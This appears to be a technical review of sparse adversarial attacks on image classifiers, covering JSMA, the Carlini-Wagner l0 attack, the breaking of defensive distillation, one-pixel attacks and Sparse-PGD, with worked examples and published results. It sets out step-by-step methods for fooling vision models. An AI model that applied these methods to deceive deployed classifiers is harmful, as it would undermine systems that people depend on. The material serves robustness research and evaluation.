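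Very few single pixels therefore pass both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs instead. For pixels p and q, it computes α = aₚ + a_q and β = bₚ + b_q. If α is positive and β is negative, the pair's score is −αβ. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with a = 5 and b = 0.1 and another with a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but the pair passes both, with α = 4.5 and β = −5.9.

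The pair score only sums the two pixels' separate derivatives. One pixel can therefore compensate for a flaw in the other, but the score doesn't measure how the two interact.

### The loop

1. Compute the derivatives at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still on the list of candidates, and take the best.
3. Push both pixels to the end of their range, which is 1 in the increasing version and 0 in the decreasing one.
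4. Remove pixels that have reached 0 or 1 from the list.
5. Stop if the network now gives the target label, if the budget is used up or if the list is empty. Otherwise start again.

The attack never restores a pixel it has changed. Papernot and colleagues call this a best-first search without backtracking.

### One round by hand

In this example, an input has four features that all start at 0, and the network gives three classes the logits A = 4, B = 1 and C = 0. The network predicts A, and the attacker wants it to predict C. The derivatives in this example are as follows.

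| Feature | A | B | C (this is a) | b = A + B | Saliency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

Only feature 3 qualifies alone, and its effect is small. The six pairs score:

| Pair | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| 1, 3 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 |
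| 1, 4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | rejected |
| 2, 3 | 0.4 | −2.5 | 1.00 |
| 2, 4 | 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.11 |
| 3, 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | rejected |

JSMA sets features 1 and 2 to 1 and removes them from the list. If the logits respond linearly, they are now A = 2.0, B = 1.2 and C = 1.8. The network still classifies the input as A, so JSMA starts a second round.

Only features 3 and 4 remain. If the derivatives haven't changed, JSMA rejects this pair and has no others to try. The pair rule helped in the first round, but here it prevents JSMA from raising feature 3 alone, which would give A = 1.7 and C = 2.4 and complete the attack with three changes.

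### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues trained a LeNet, a small convolutional network for reading digits, which classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and attacked every image nine times, once for each wrong digit, for a total of 270,000 targeted attacks. Each attack could raise at most 14.5% of the pixels to full brightness, which allows 56 rounds of two pixels each, or 112 pixels.

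The attacks reached their target in 97.10% of cases. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. Including the failed attacks, which used up the whole budget, raises the average to 4.44%. Attacks succeeded less often when the target was 1 or 7 than when it was 0, 8 or 9.

Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attacks and changing 3.62% of pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels leaves the network with less information to extract. It may also matter that most of an MNIST image is already black and can't get darker. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) proposes one variant that needs no target label and another that also doesn't require choosing between brightening and darkening in advance.

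To check that the attacked images still showed the original digit, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk. Participants said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered images, about 90% of images with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed (112 pixels), and 71% of images with more pixels changed. So most attacks within the 112-pixel budget leave the digit readable, but the five-point drop suggests that a few of the attacks counted as successes also changed what people saw.

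### The cost of scoring pairs

An input with M components has M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and JSMA scores all of those still available in every round.

| Input | Components | Pairs in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 x 28 | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 x 32 in colour | 3,072 | 4.7 million |
| ImageNet, 224 x 224 in colour | 150,528 | 11.3 billion |
| ImageNet, 299 x 299 in colour | 268,203 | 36 billion |

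Doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many components and sixteen times as many pairs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* puts the work at about 2³⁶ per step for the largest images in the table and therefore lists JSMA as failing on all of ImageNet. JSMA can run without the search over pairs, but its success rate then falls sharply.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FastJSMA*, state that the attack's computation is proportional to M² times the number of classes. They attribute the attack's disuse to this and to the separate derivative computation for each class. The separate computations are avoidable because bᵢ is the derivative of the sum of the other logits. Two gradient computations, one for the target logit and one for that sum, give every aᵢ and bᵢ, regardless of the number of classes.

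FastJSMA also computes two gradients, one for lowering the current class's output and one for raising the others'. It rescales and adds them, then ranks single pixels by the result, which approximates JSMA's score. The attack is untargeted. Gao and colleagues report success rates comparable to JSMA's in 2.9% of JSMA's running time on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100, and their attack runs on ImageNet, where JSMA ran out of memory.

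Another way to avoid changing components in pairs is to choose the step size more carefully. *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet photograph on which a one-component version of JSMA made no progress in over 3,000 iterations. The paper's own attack also uses derivatives to select a component, but first multiplies each derivative by the distance that component can still move. It then tests ten random step sizes in each direction by running the model on each result, and keeps the best. On the same photograph, it needed fewer than 400 iterations.

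On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this attack fooled every correctly classified test image and changed 17 channel values on average. A slower gradient attack in the same comparison changed only 8.3 but ran the model about 19 times as often. Better step sizes made the saliency approach fast and reliable, but the sets of changes it finds are still not close to the smallest.

### Shrinking the set instead of growing it

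Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's l0 attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, works in the opposite direction. It begins with permission to change every pixel and withdraws that permission one pixel at a time. The workhorse is an l2 attack, which looks for a change δ that is small in total size and produces the target label:

> minimise ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ)

Here f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero if that difference is negative. The constant c sets how much the label matters compared with the size of the change. One round goes as follows:

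1. Run the l2 attack on the pixels that may still change. It starts from the previous round's solution, which saves most of the work.
2. At the attacked image, multiply the derivative of f for each pixel by the amount that pixel has changed. The product estimates how much the pixel contributes to the error.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there for good.

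The attack stops when the l2 attack no longer finds an error, and it returns the last one found. To avoid stopping too early, it starts c at a very low value, such as 0.0001, and doubles it after each failure, up to around 10¹⁰. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change, rather than the smallest product of change and derivative as in step 2, led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

Carlini and Wagner compared this attack with JSMA on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran JSMA both with derivatives of the logits and with derivatives of the probabilities. The table gives the mean number of changes for the easiest wrong label, a random one and the hardest one.

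| Attack | MNIST: easiest / random / hardest | CIFAR-10: easiest / random / hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner l0 | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 |
| JSMA, logits | 20 / 56 / 180 | 20 / 58 / 150 |
| JSMA, probabilities | 17 / 45 / 100 | 25 / 110 / 240 |

JSMA needed between two and ten times as many changes. The comparison is cleaner on MNIST, because each pixel there has only one channel value. Carlini and Wagner counted a success no matter how many changes it took, so it means little that nearly every attack in the table eventually succeeded. The lack of a cap probably also explains part of why JSMA changed 56 pixels here but only 32 in the experiments of Papernot and colleagues, who allowed at most 112.

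On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the l0 attack succeeded on all 1,000 test photographs. It changed 48 pixels on average to cause any error, 410 to reach a random label and 5,200 to reach the least likely one. However, Carlini and Wagner estimate that the attack is 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised version of JSMA.

### Defensive distillation

JSMA's most consequential failure was against a defence called defensive distillation, because researchers concluded that the defended model was robust when the attack was just weak. The defence trains a network while dividing its logits by a constant T, such as 100, before the softmax. It then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's probabilities, again dividing by T, and removes the division when the second network is used. In the original tests on MNIST, JSMA succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1 and 0.5% at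 T = 100.

JSMA with probabilities fails on a distilled network because the network's logits are so large. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one. Once the division is removed, the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that their derivatives round to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and JSMA can't use them to rank components.

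JSMA with logits fails for another reason. The sum bᵢ treats all other classes alike, including those with no chance of being predicted. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, the attack rejects the pixel, although the second change has almost no effect on the outcome. Larger logits make such irrelevant changes larger as well. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) addresses this weakness by giving less weight to the derivatives of low-probability classes.

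Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired the attack with small changes in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by T again before the softmax and used the derivatives of the resulting probabilities. They also replaced the product in the score with a difference, a − b, and scored single pixels. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels, so the distilled network was no harder to attack.

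Carlini and Wagner found that they lost no accuracy by scoring single pixels instead of pairs. Probabilities sum to one, so bᵢ = −aᵢ, and the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest aᵢ. JSMA needs its computationally heavy search over pairs only because it uses logits.

The l0 attack that shrinks its set of pixels also succeeded on every image against distilled networks, which were first reported to be almost completely resistant. For random targets, it needed to change 19 pixels on MNIST, compared with 16 without distillation, and 15 on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.

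### How greedy choices go wrong

A greedy attack takes the step that looks best now and does not reconsider it. This fails when components help only in combination, as in the first section's example of two components whose derivatives are both zero at the start. Papernot and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a tiny network that they trained to output 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Its derivatives are small whenever either input is close to 0. In an image with hundreds of other pixels, JSMA would rank such a pair near the bottom. Scoring pairs does not help, because the sum of two tiny derivatives is still tiny.

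An attack that shrinks its set has a partial advantage here. Once both inputs have changed, both derivatives can be large, and the attack will keep both inputs in the set. However, the l2 attack must first reach an image where both have changed, and it also follows derivatives from the original image.

Derivatives can mislead after a large step even when only one component is involved. Suppose the margin depends on a single component x, which starts at 0:

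> m = 0.3 − 2x + 3x²

The derivative at the start is −2, so a full step to x = 1 should lower the margin from 0.3 to −1.7, but the margin rises to 1.3. The classifier mislabels the input at x = 1/3, where the margin is about −0.03, but a JSMA-style step jumps over that point. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) proves that when an attack changes one pixel with C channels, the predicted change in the margin is off by at most λC/2, where λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as that pixel moves. In the example λ is 6 and C is 1, so the limit is 3, which equals the difference between the predicted change of −2 and the actual change of +1.

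The same study tested this on real networks. It paused a search partway through, used the gradient to predict how much changing each further pixel would change the margin, and then made each change to measure the actual effect. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks, the correlation between prediction and result was only 0.10 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On five ImageNet networks, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. On two of these, changing the pixels predicted to help the attack most made the margin worse on average. JSMA would change such pixels anyway, because it never checks whether a step has helped.

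Derivatives were often better at identifying pixels to remove from the set of changed pixels than pixels to add. On four robustly trained ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss from undoing a change was 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for ranking pixels to add. This fits the advantage of the Carlini and Wagner attack over JSMA, although the study tested neither attack. The pattern was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where the correlation for removals was at most 0.25 on seven of twelve networks.

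Removal can go wrong even on a linear score. In the five-component model from the first section, with s = 3.0, changing components 1 and 5 is enough. If the l2 attack finds the smallest total change that brings s to zero, the components contribute as follows.

| Component | Largest possible fall in s | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
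| 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | frozen | frozen |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.16 | frozen |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.52 |

Components 3 and 4 tie in the first round, and the attack freezes 3, then 4. In the third round component 1 contributes least, so the attack freezes it. But components 2 and 5 can lower s by at most 2.9, so the l2 attack fails and the search ends with three changes instead of two. The rule ranks components by their current contribution, not by what they could contribute if pushed further. Component 2 was already at its limit, while component 1 had used less than half of its range.

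### JSMA today

JSMA is now mainly a historical baseline. Stronger attacks still use the gradient to pick candidate components but search more widely. Croce and colleagues found that a JSMA variant did poorly on ImageNet. The original JSMA still appears in new work, including attacks on malware detectors. *NCCR* (2025), a method for detecting adversarial inputs, uses JSMA as its example of an l0 attack.

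Attack libraries such as CleverHans and Torchattacks implement JSMA, and their default settings affect the results. If the user names no target, CleverHans picks a random wrong label, which usually takes more changes to reach than causing any error. Torchattacks lets JSMA change up to 10% of the components by default. On CIFAR-10 that is about 307 channel values, whereas the 24-pixel budget of Croce and colleagues covers 72.

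In a GitHub discussion, a user of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox pointed out that its saliency formula differs from the published one. The reply was that the main part of the gradient is the same and the missing terms may be negligible in many applications. Anyone who reports a JSMA result should therefore name the library and version, how the targets were chosen, and the budget.

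## One-pixel attacks: searching with an evolutionary algorithm

Unlike JSMA, which needs the network's derivatives, the one-pixel attack needs only the probability that the network gives each class, so it also works on models without usable gradients. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) let the attacker change one pixel (k = 1) to any colour, and ran smaller tests with k = 3 and k = 5.

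### How the search works

Five numbers describe a one-pixel attack: two coordinates and a red, a green and a blue value. Three pixels take 15 numbers. Su and colleagues search over these numbers with differential evolution, an algorithm that keeps a population of candidate solutions and builds new ones from the differences between old ones. In the final version of the paper, it works as follows:

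1. Draw 400 random candidates. The coordinates are uniform over the image, and the colour values come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
2. Apply each candidate to the original image, run the model and record the candidate's fitness. In a targeted attack, fitness is the probability of the target class, which should rise. In the untargeted attack on ImageNet, it is the probability of the true class, which should fall.
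3. For each candidate i, pick three candidates r1, r2 and r3 at random and combine them into a child:

> childᵢ = x_r1 + F·(x_r2 − x_r3), with F = 0.5

4. Run the model on the child. If the child is fitter than candidate i, it takes that candidate's place.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 rounds. Stop early if the target class passes 90% (CIFAR-10 images from Kaggle, described below) or the true class drops below 5% (ImageNet).

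Many forms of differential evolution also use crossover, which copies some numbers from candidate i into the child. Su and colleagues leave this step out, so a child inherits nothing from the candidate it competes with unless that candidate is one of the three used to create it.

Earlier versions of the paper, including the one from February 2018, print a plus sign between x_r2 and x_r3 where the final version has a minus sign. In an implementation, the plus sign would push coordinates and colours steadily upwards. Nearly a third of the colour values drawn in step 1 fall outside the range from 0 to 255, and the paper gives no rule for bringing them back. The obvious choice is to clip them to the nearest end of the range.

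### One update by hand

Suppose the attacker wants a network to label a picture of a dog as a cat. The candidates below are invented.

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_r1 | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| x_r2 | 18 | 9 | 250 | 120 | 30 |
| x_r3 | 10 | 15 | 130 | 60 | 110 |
| Half of x_r2 − x_r3 | 4 | −3 | 60 | 30 | −40 |
| Child | 16 | 17 | 260 | 70 | 50 |

Clipping lowers the red value to 255, so the child changes the pixel in column 16, row 17 to a strong red. Suppose candidate i changes a different pixel to green, and the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.12 for the resulting image. If the probability for the child's image is 0.19, the child replaces candidate i. If it is 0.08, the attack discards the child and keeps candidate i.

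The steps shrink as the search goes on. At first the candidates are spread across the image, so the differences between them are large and children land far from their parents. Once the survivors gather around one promising pixel, the differences are small and the search mostly adjusts that pixel's colour. If they gather around the wrong pixel, the small steps make it hard for the search to reach a better one.

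### Results on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks, the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. They first used the test set from Kaggle's CIFAR-10 competition, which has 300,000 images, some of them rotated, clipped, blurred or with bad pixels added by an unpublished procedure. They also used the standard CIFAR-10 test set, for which they retrained the networks to a similar accuracy.

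| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 85.6% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| Kaggle images, targeted | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Kaggle images, untargeted | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Standard test set, targeted | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |
| Standard test set, untargeted | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

On the Kaggle images, they ran nine targeted attacks on each of 500 images per network and counted an untargeted success if at least one attack worked. The three untargeted success rates average 67.97%, the figure in the abstract. On the standard test set, the average is 29.7%. The abstract mentions this second experiment but doesn't give its numbers.

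The standard set gives the better estimate for an ordinary classifier, because Su and colleagues attacked only images from it that the network classified correctly. Their Kaggle experiment also included images the network got wrong. For those, they appear to have used the network's own prediction as the true label, so an attack that corrected a mistake could count as a success. This probably explains only part of the gap. If the accuracies in the table also hold for the Kaggle images, the network misclassified about 15% of them before any attack, and leaving those out could lower the 67.97% success rate to about 62% at the lowest. Most of the difference would then come from the Kaggle set's altered images, on which the networks are less confident.

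The stopping rule also changed. On the Kaggle images, the search ran until the target class reached 90% probability, and the average confidence in the wrong label was 65% to 80%. On the standard set, it stopped as soon as the target class became more probable than the original class, and the average confidence was 54% to 60%. Su and colleagues attribute the lower confidence to the networks' better accuracy on clean images, but stopping sooner would also lower it.

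Some label changes were much easier than others. Changing one pixel often made the network classify a cat as a dog, but rarely as an automobile. The pattern was roughly symmetric between pairs of classes, with exceptions such as ships, which were often classified as airplanes, while airplanes were seldom classified as ships. In one rare case, changing one pixel could move a picture of a dog into any of the other nine classes.

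### Did the evolutionary search help?

Su and colleagues compared their search with random guessing, which changes a random pixel to a random colour. Guessing succeeded on 49.70% of the Kaggle images for AllConv, 41.72% for NiN and 15.57% for VGG16. Differential evolution did better on all three networks, by 48 percentage points on VGG16.

The comparison may not have been fair. The paper describes the random search as 100 trials per image, but also states that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. Neither figure matches the settings above, under which differential evolution makes at most about 40,000 evaluations for one target. If the random search had only 100 trials, the result doesn't show that evolution is better for the same number of evaluations. It would still mean that trying fewer than a tenth of the pixels was enough to change AllConv's classification of half of the images.

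*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), which presents a related few-pixel attack, points out that the one-pixel attack uses only one simple variant of differential evolution, with F fixed at 0.5 and no crossover, and leaves open how other variants compare. It also notes that the attacker needs access to every pixel to find the best one. The one-pixel budget applies only to the final image, so the attacker can try changing any pixel during the search.

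### Three and five pixels

With three pixels, the targeted success rate on the Kaggle images was 40.57% and the untargeted rate was 86.53%. With five pixels, the rates were 44.00% and 86.34%. Going from one pixel to three roughly doubled the targeted rate on AllConv, but going from three to five seems to have changed little.

The second comparison is doubtful because the paper is inconsistent about which network was used for the five-pixel attack. The experiment description lists AllConv for both budgets, but the results caption lists NiN for five pixels. On the same network and images, a perfect attack could not do worse with five pixels than with three, since it could leave two of them unchanged. The slightly lower untargeted success rate with five pixels therefore reflects either a different network or sample, or a search that is less effective over 25 numbers than over 15.

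### Why the headline figure kept changing

Many readers know the attack by a success rate from an early version of its paper. For example, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a survey from January 2018, reports that the attack succeeded on 70.97% of images across three networks, with 97.47% average confidence in the wrong labels.

| Version | CIFAR-10 figure | Average confidence | ImageNet figure |
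|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.8% | | |
| Second | 70.97% | 97.47% | |
| February 2018 | 68.36% | 73.22% | 41.22% of 600 images |
| Later revision | 68.36% | 73.22% | 16.04% of 150 images |
| Final | 67.97% | 74.03% | 16.04% of 105 images |

The last change in the CIFAR-10 average, from 68.36% in the later revision to 67.97% in the final version, comes from NiN, the only one of the three networks whose rate changed (from 72.85% to 71.66%). The stated stopping threshold rose from 50% to 90% between these versions, but AllConv's success rate and confidence stayed the same, which suggests that the description was corrected rather than the experiment rerun. The published versions don't explain the earlier drops from 73.8% to 70.97% and then to 68.36%.

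In February 2018, Su and colleagues wrote that the 68.36% referred to the CIFAR-10 test set. The later revision attributes the same figure to the Kaggle images and adds the much lower results on the standard set. This change matters more than the exact digits, because anyone who cites about 70% as the rate for ordinary CIFAR-10 images is relying on the earlier label.

The final version still states that one pixel is enough to create adversarial images "from most of the natural images", although the corrected table lists rates of 35.20% and 31.40%.

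### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, a 2012 network with 57.3% accuracy. The final version of their paper reports that untargeted attacks succeeded on 16.04% of 105 images, or about 17, with an average confidence of 22.91% in the wrong label. With so few images, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 24%.

The drop from 41.22% is larger than chance would explain. Su and colleagues switched from validation to test images between those versions, but they don't explain the different result. AlexNet gets about 43% of ImageNet images wrong without any attack, so counting those errors as successes would give a figure near 41% even if the attack did almost nothing. It is unclear from the versions whether this happened.

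Su and colleagues converted the photographs from JPEG to PNG, a lossless format, scaled them to 227 x 227 pixels, and then changed one pixel. They scaled by the nearest-neighbour method, which copies individual pixels, so an attacker could in principle get the same effect by changing one well-chosen pixel of a larger photograph. Many systems average neighbouring pixels when they shrink an image, which would dilute a single changed pixel, and JPEG compression would also disturb it.

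In another respect, the 16.04% success rate may understate AlexNet's weakness. The resized images have 51,529 pixels, 50 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but Su and colleagues kept the same 400 candidates and 100 rounds. The search used 25,600 evaluations on average, or one for every two pixels. Su and colleagues expected a larger population or more rounds to raise the success rate.

### Trying every pixel

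For k = 1 on a small image, a tester can replace the evolutionary search by trying every pixel position with each of eight extreme colours. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, which gives 8,192 changed versions. The tester runs the model on all of them and checks whether it mislabels any.

This takes fewer evaluations than differential evolution, which averaged 12,400 on NiN, 16,000 on AllConv and 20,000 on VGG16 in the Kaggle experiment. There, the search often continued after the first error, and each run aimed at a single target class. Nine runs of 100 rounds, one for each target, would take about 360,000 evaluations. The complete list tests all nine targets together, because each evaluation returns whichever label the model predicts. It needs only that label, not the probabilities, and every tester gets the same result.

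If the list contains no errors, changing any single pixel to an extreme colour won't make the network misclassify the image. A colour in between still might, because a neural network's margin can be smaller in the middle of the range than at either end, as in the previous section's example.

Adding a middle value for each channel gives 27 colours and 27,648 runs. Five values per channel give 125 colours and 128,000 runs. Both options still leave some colours untested, and only the exact proofs in a later section can cover them all. A feature budget of one takes 6,144 runs, since each of the 3,072 channel values is tested at its two extremes.

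The approach scales poorly. Changing one pixel of a 227 x 227 image takes 412,232 runs, which is slow but possible for a sample of images. Changing two pixels on CIFAR-10 takes 33.5 million, because there are 523,776 pairs of positions and 64 pairs of extreme colours. From k = 2 onwards, a practical attack has to search selectively. CornerSearch, the random search's predecessor, ranks the single-pixel results and combines the best ones.

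### The local-search attack

Nina Narodytska and Shiva Kasiviswanathan published the other early few-pixel method in 2017. Their attack also uses only the model's scores, but it builds up a set of changed pixels instead of evolving a fixed number. It starts with a random selection of pixels, changes each in turn, and measures how far the true class's score falls. It keeps the changes that lower the score most and tests the pixels around them in the next round. The attack stops when the model's label is wrong or it reaches the limit on rounds.

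This is a greedy search, like JSMA, but it uses trial changes instead of derivatives. It tries pixels next to those that have already worked, which saves queries if damaging pixels lie close together, but it can miss a distant pixel that would have had a larger effect.

Su and colleagues list their results beside those of the local search, which fooled NiN on 97.89% of images by changing 33 pixels on average, and VGG on 97.98% by changing 30. Their own attack fooled NiN on 35.20% and VGG on 31.40% with one pixel. The local search seeks an error with few changes, while theirs allows exactly one, but the figures do show how much an attacker gains from being able to change about 3% of the image. Su and colleagues also credit Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan with the only earlier mention of changing a label through one pixel, although that work used single pixels as a starting point and did not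 measure how often they were enough.

### Later studies and newer models

One follow-up study, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), kept the settings of the evolutionary search but counted only attacks on correctly classified images, which removes one of the ambiguities in the Kaggle results.

Results from other attacks give a rough check on the original figures. Croce and Hein's attack changed a median of two pixels on a CIFAR-10 network, so one pixel was not enough for about half of the images or more. That fits the 23% to 35% on the standard test set better than the 68% on the Kaggle images. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 48 pixels on Inception v3, which gives no reason to expect one pixel to be enough on most large photographs.

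There is little evidence on current models. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, searched for work published between October 2017 and February 2026 and selected 32 studies. They found that most attacks still rely on differential evolution, and they criticise the field for narrow data sets, overuse of toy benchmarks and inconsistent measures. They could not obtain 25 of the 73 papers that had passed their first screening, so their selection is incomplete.

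The original experiments don't support the general claim by Morshed and colleagues that one-pixel attacks can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification". On the standard CIFAR-10 images, about 70% of attacks failed, and on ImageNet the average confidence in the wrong label was 23%. All four networks tested date from 2015 or earlier, and none had been adversarially trained.

The review lists the vulnerability of transformers as a priority for future research. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers before comparing the patches with one another. A single changed pixel affects only one patch at first, but the later comparisons can spread the effect across the whole image, so we can't tell from the design alone whether the model is safer. Trying every extreme colour at every pixel would measure this directly, but it would take 401,408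 runs for each 224 x 224 image.

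## Gradient attacks under a limit on the number of changes

Most gradient attacks that limit the size of the changes use projected gradient descent (PGD), which can change every component at once. PGD repeatedly takes a step that raises the model's loss, then moves to the closest allowed input. Under an l∞ limit, this move clips each component's change independently, for example to at most 8/255. Under an l0 limit, only k components may keep their changes, so PGD must also select which ones.

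### PGD0: keep the k largest changes

Croce and Hein adapted PGD to the l0 count in 2019 and called the result PGD0. After each gradient step, it finds the closest image with at most k changed pixels as follows:

1. Clip every colour value to the allowed range.
2. Calculate a gain for each pixel. The gain is the reduction in squared distance to the proposed image if the pixel keeps its clipped colour instead of returning to its original one.
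3. Keep the k pixels with the largest gains and restore all others.

If the proposed values lie within the range, the gain is the squared change, so PGD0 keeps the k largest changes. Otherwise, it may keep a smaller change over a larger one. Suppose k = 1 and the step proposes moving one greyscale pixel from 0.9 to 1.3 and another from 0.5 to 0.8. The first change is larger, but that pixel can only reach 1, so its gain is 0.4² − 0.3² = 0.07. The second pixel's gain is 0.3² = 0.09, so PGD0 keeps the second change.

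This projection is exact, but it makes the search get stuck. Suppose an image has three greyscale pixels, k = 1, and pixel 1 has already changed by 0.6. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the three pixels are 0.5, 2.0 and −1.0, so the loss is most sensitive to pixel 2. A step that moves the steepest pixel by 0.1 brings the total changes to 0.625, 0.1 and −0.05. PGD0 keeps the change to pixel 1 and resets the other two changes to zero. In the next round, the change to pixel 2 starts from zero and again gets no further than 0.1. Pixel 2 can replace pixel 1 only if a single step moves it further than pixel 1 has moved in total.

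Larger steps make replacement easier but cause a different problem. If a pixel can move by at most r and the step proposes a larger change c, the pixel's gain is c² − (c − r)² = r(2c − r). When c is far larger than r, this is roughly 2cr, so PGD0 ranks pixels by their gradient times the distance they can move. This ranking is correct for a linear score, but in a neural network gradients predict the effect of such large changes poorly, as the previous sections showed.

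Two allowed attacks can also be very far apart. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) derives a much larger upper bound on this distance for l0 than for the usual l1, l2 and l∞ limits, and concludes that the loss in l0 training is more rugged. Its training allows changes to 360 channel values, so two attacks at different positions can be √720 ≈ 27 apart in l2 distance, whereas two attacks within an l2 limit of 0.5 are at most 1 apart.

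### Sparse-PGD: store positions and values separately

Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, avoids PGD0's resets by storing a planned change p for every channel of every pixel and a position score u for every pixel. The k pixels with the highest scores form the mask m, and the attacked image is x + m·p. All other pixels keep their original colours, but the attack still stores their scores and planned changes.

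One step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the attacked image and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to each change.
2. Move the planned changes by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them to the allowed range.
3. For each pixel, multiply g by the planned change, add up the channels and multiply by the slope of the sigmoid function at u. Scale the resulting list to a fixed length β and add it to the scores.
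4. Give the k pixels with the highest scores a mask value of 1, and all others 0.
5. If the mask has stayed the same for three steps and the model is still right, draw new scores at random.

The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It preserves the order of the scores, but its slope is largest at zero, so scores far from zero change more slowly. Step 4 has no useful derivative, because a slight change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged. Zhong and Liu therefore ignore this step when they calculate the gradient of the scores.

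In the example with three pixels, let β = 0.5 and hold the gradient and planned changes fixed for two steps.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the loss | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Planned change | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Product | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score at the start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Score after one step | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Score after two steps | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.43 |

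Pixel 2 catches up over two steps and replaces pixel 1. PGD0 would have prevented this. The random restart in step 5 helps when no pixel catches up by itself.

Sparse-PGD has two versions, which differ in step 2. The version with the *sparse gradient* multiplies g by the mask, so it adjusts the colours of only the k pixels currently changed in the image. The version with the *unprojected gradient* multiplies g by the sigmoid of the scores. The sigmoid is always positive and the step uses only the sign of the result, so every pixel's planned colour moves by a full step, even outside the mask. Zhong and Liu find the sparse gradient better at refining a given set of pixels and the unprojected gradient better at exploring new sets.

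### Results with 20 pixels

Zhong and Liu compared the attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, allowing each to change at most 20 pixels. They ran each attack for 10,000 iterations or until it stopped improving. The table gives robust accuracy on five of their networks, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, uses only the model's scores.

| Network | SparseFool | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, sparse | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS |
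|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l∞ training (PORT) | 54.5% | 21.4% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 8.5% |
| l2 training (PORT) | 55.0% | 17.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| l1 training (l1-APGD) | 65.4% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| l0 training (sTRADES) | 88.3% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% |

PGD0 does almost as well as the best attacks on the ordinary network, so its weakness shows only on networks that resist attacks. On the l1-trained network, it leaves more than twice as many images correctly classified as Sparse-PGD does. SAIF, an earlier attack that also separates positions from values but updates them with a different algorithm, leaves 55.6% of images correctly classified on that network.

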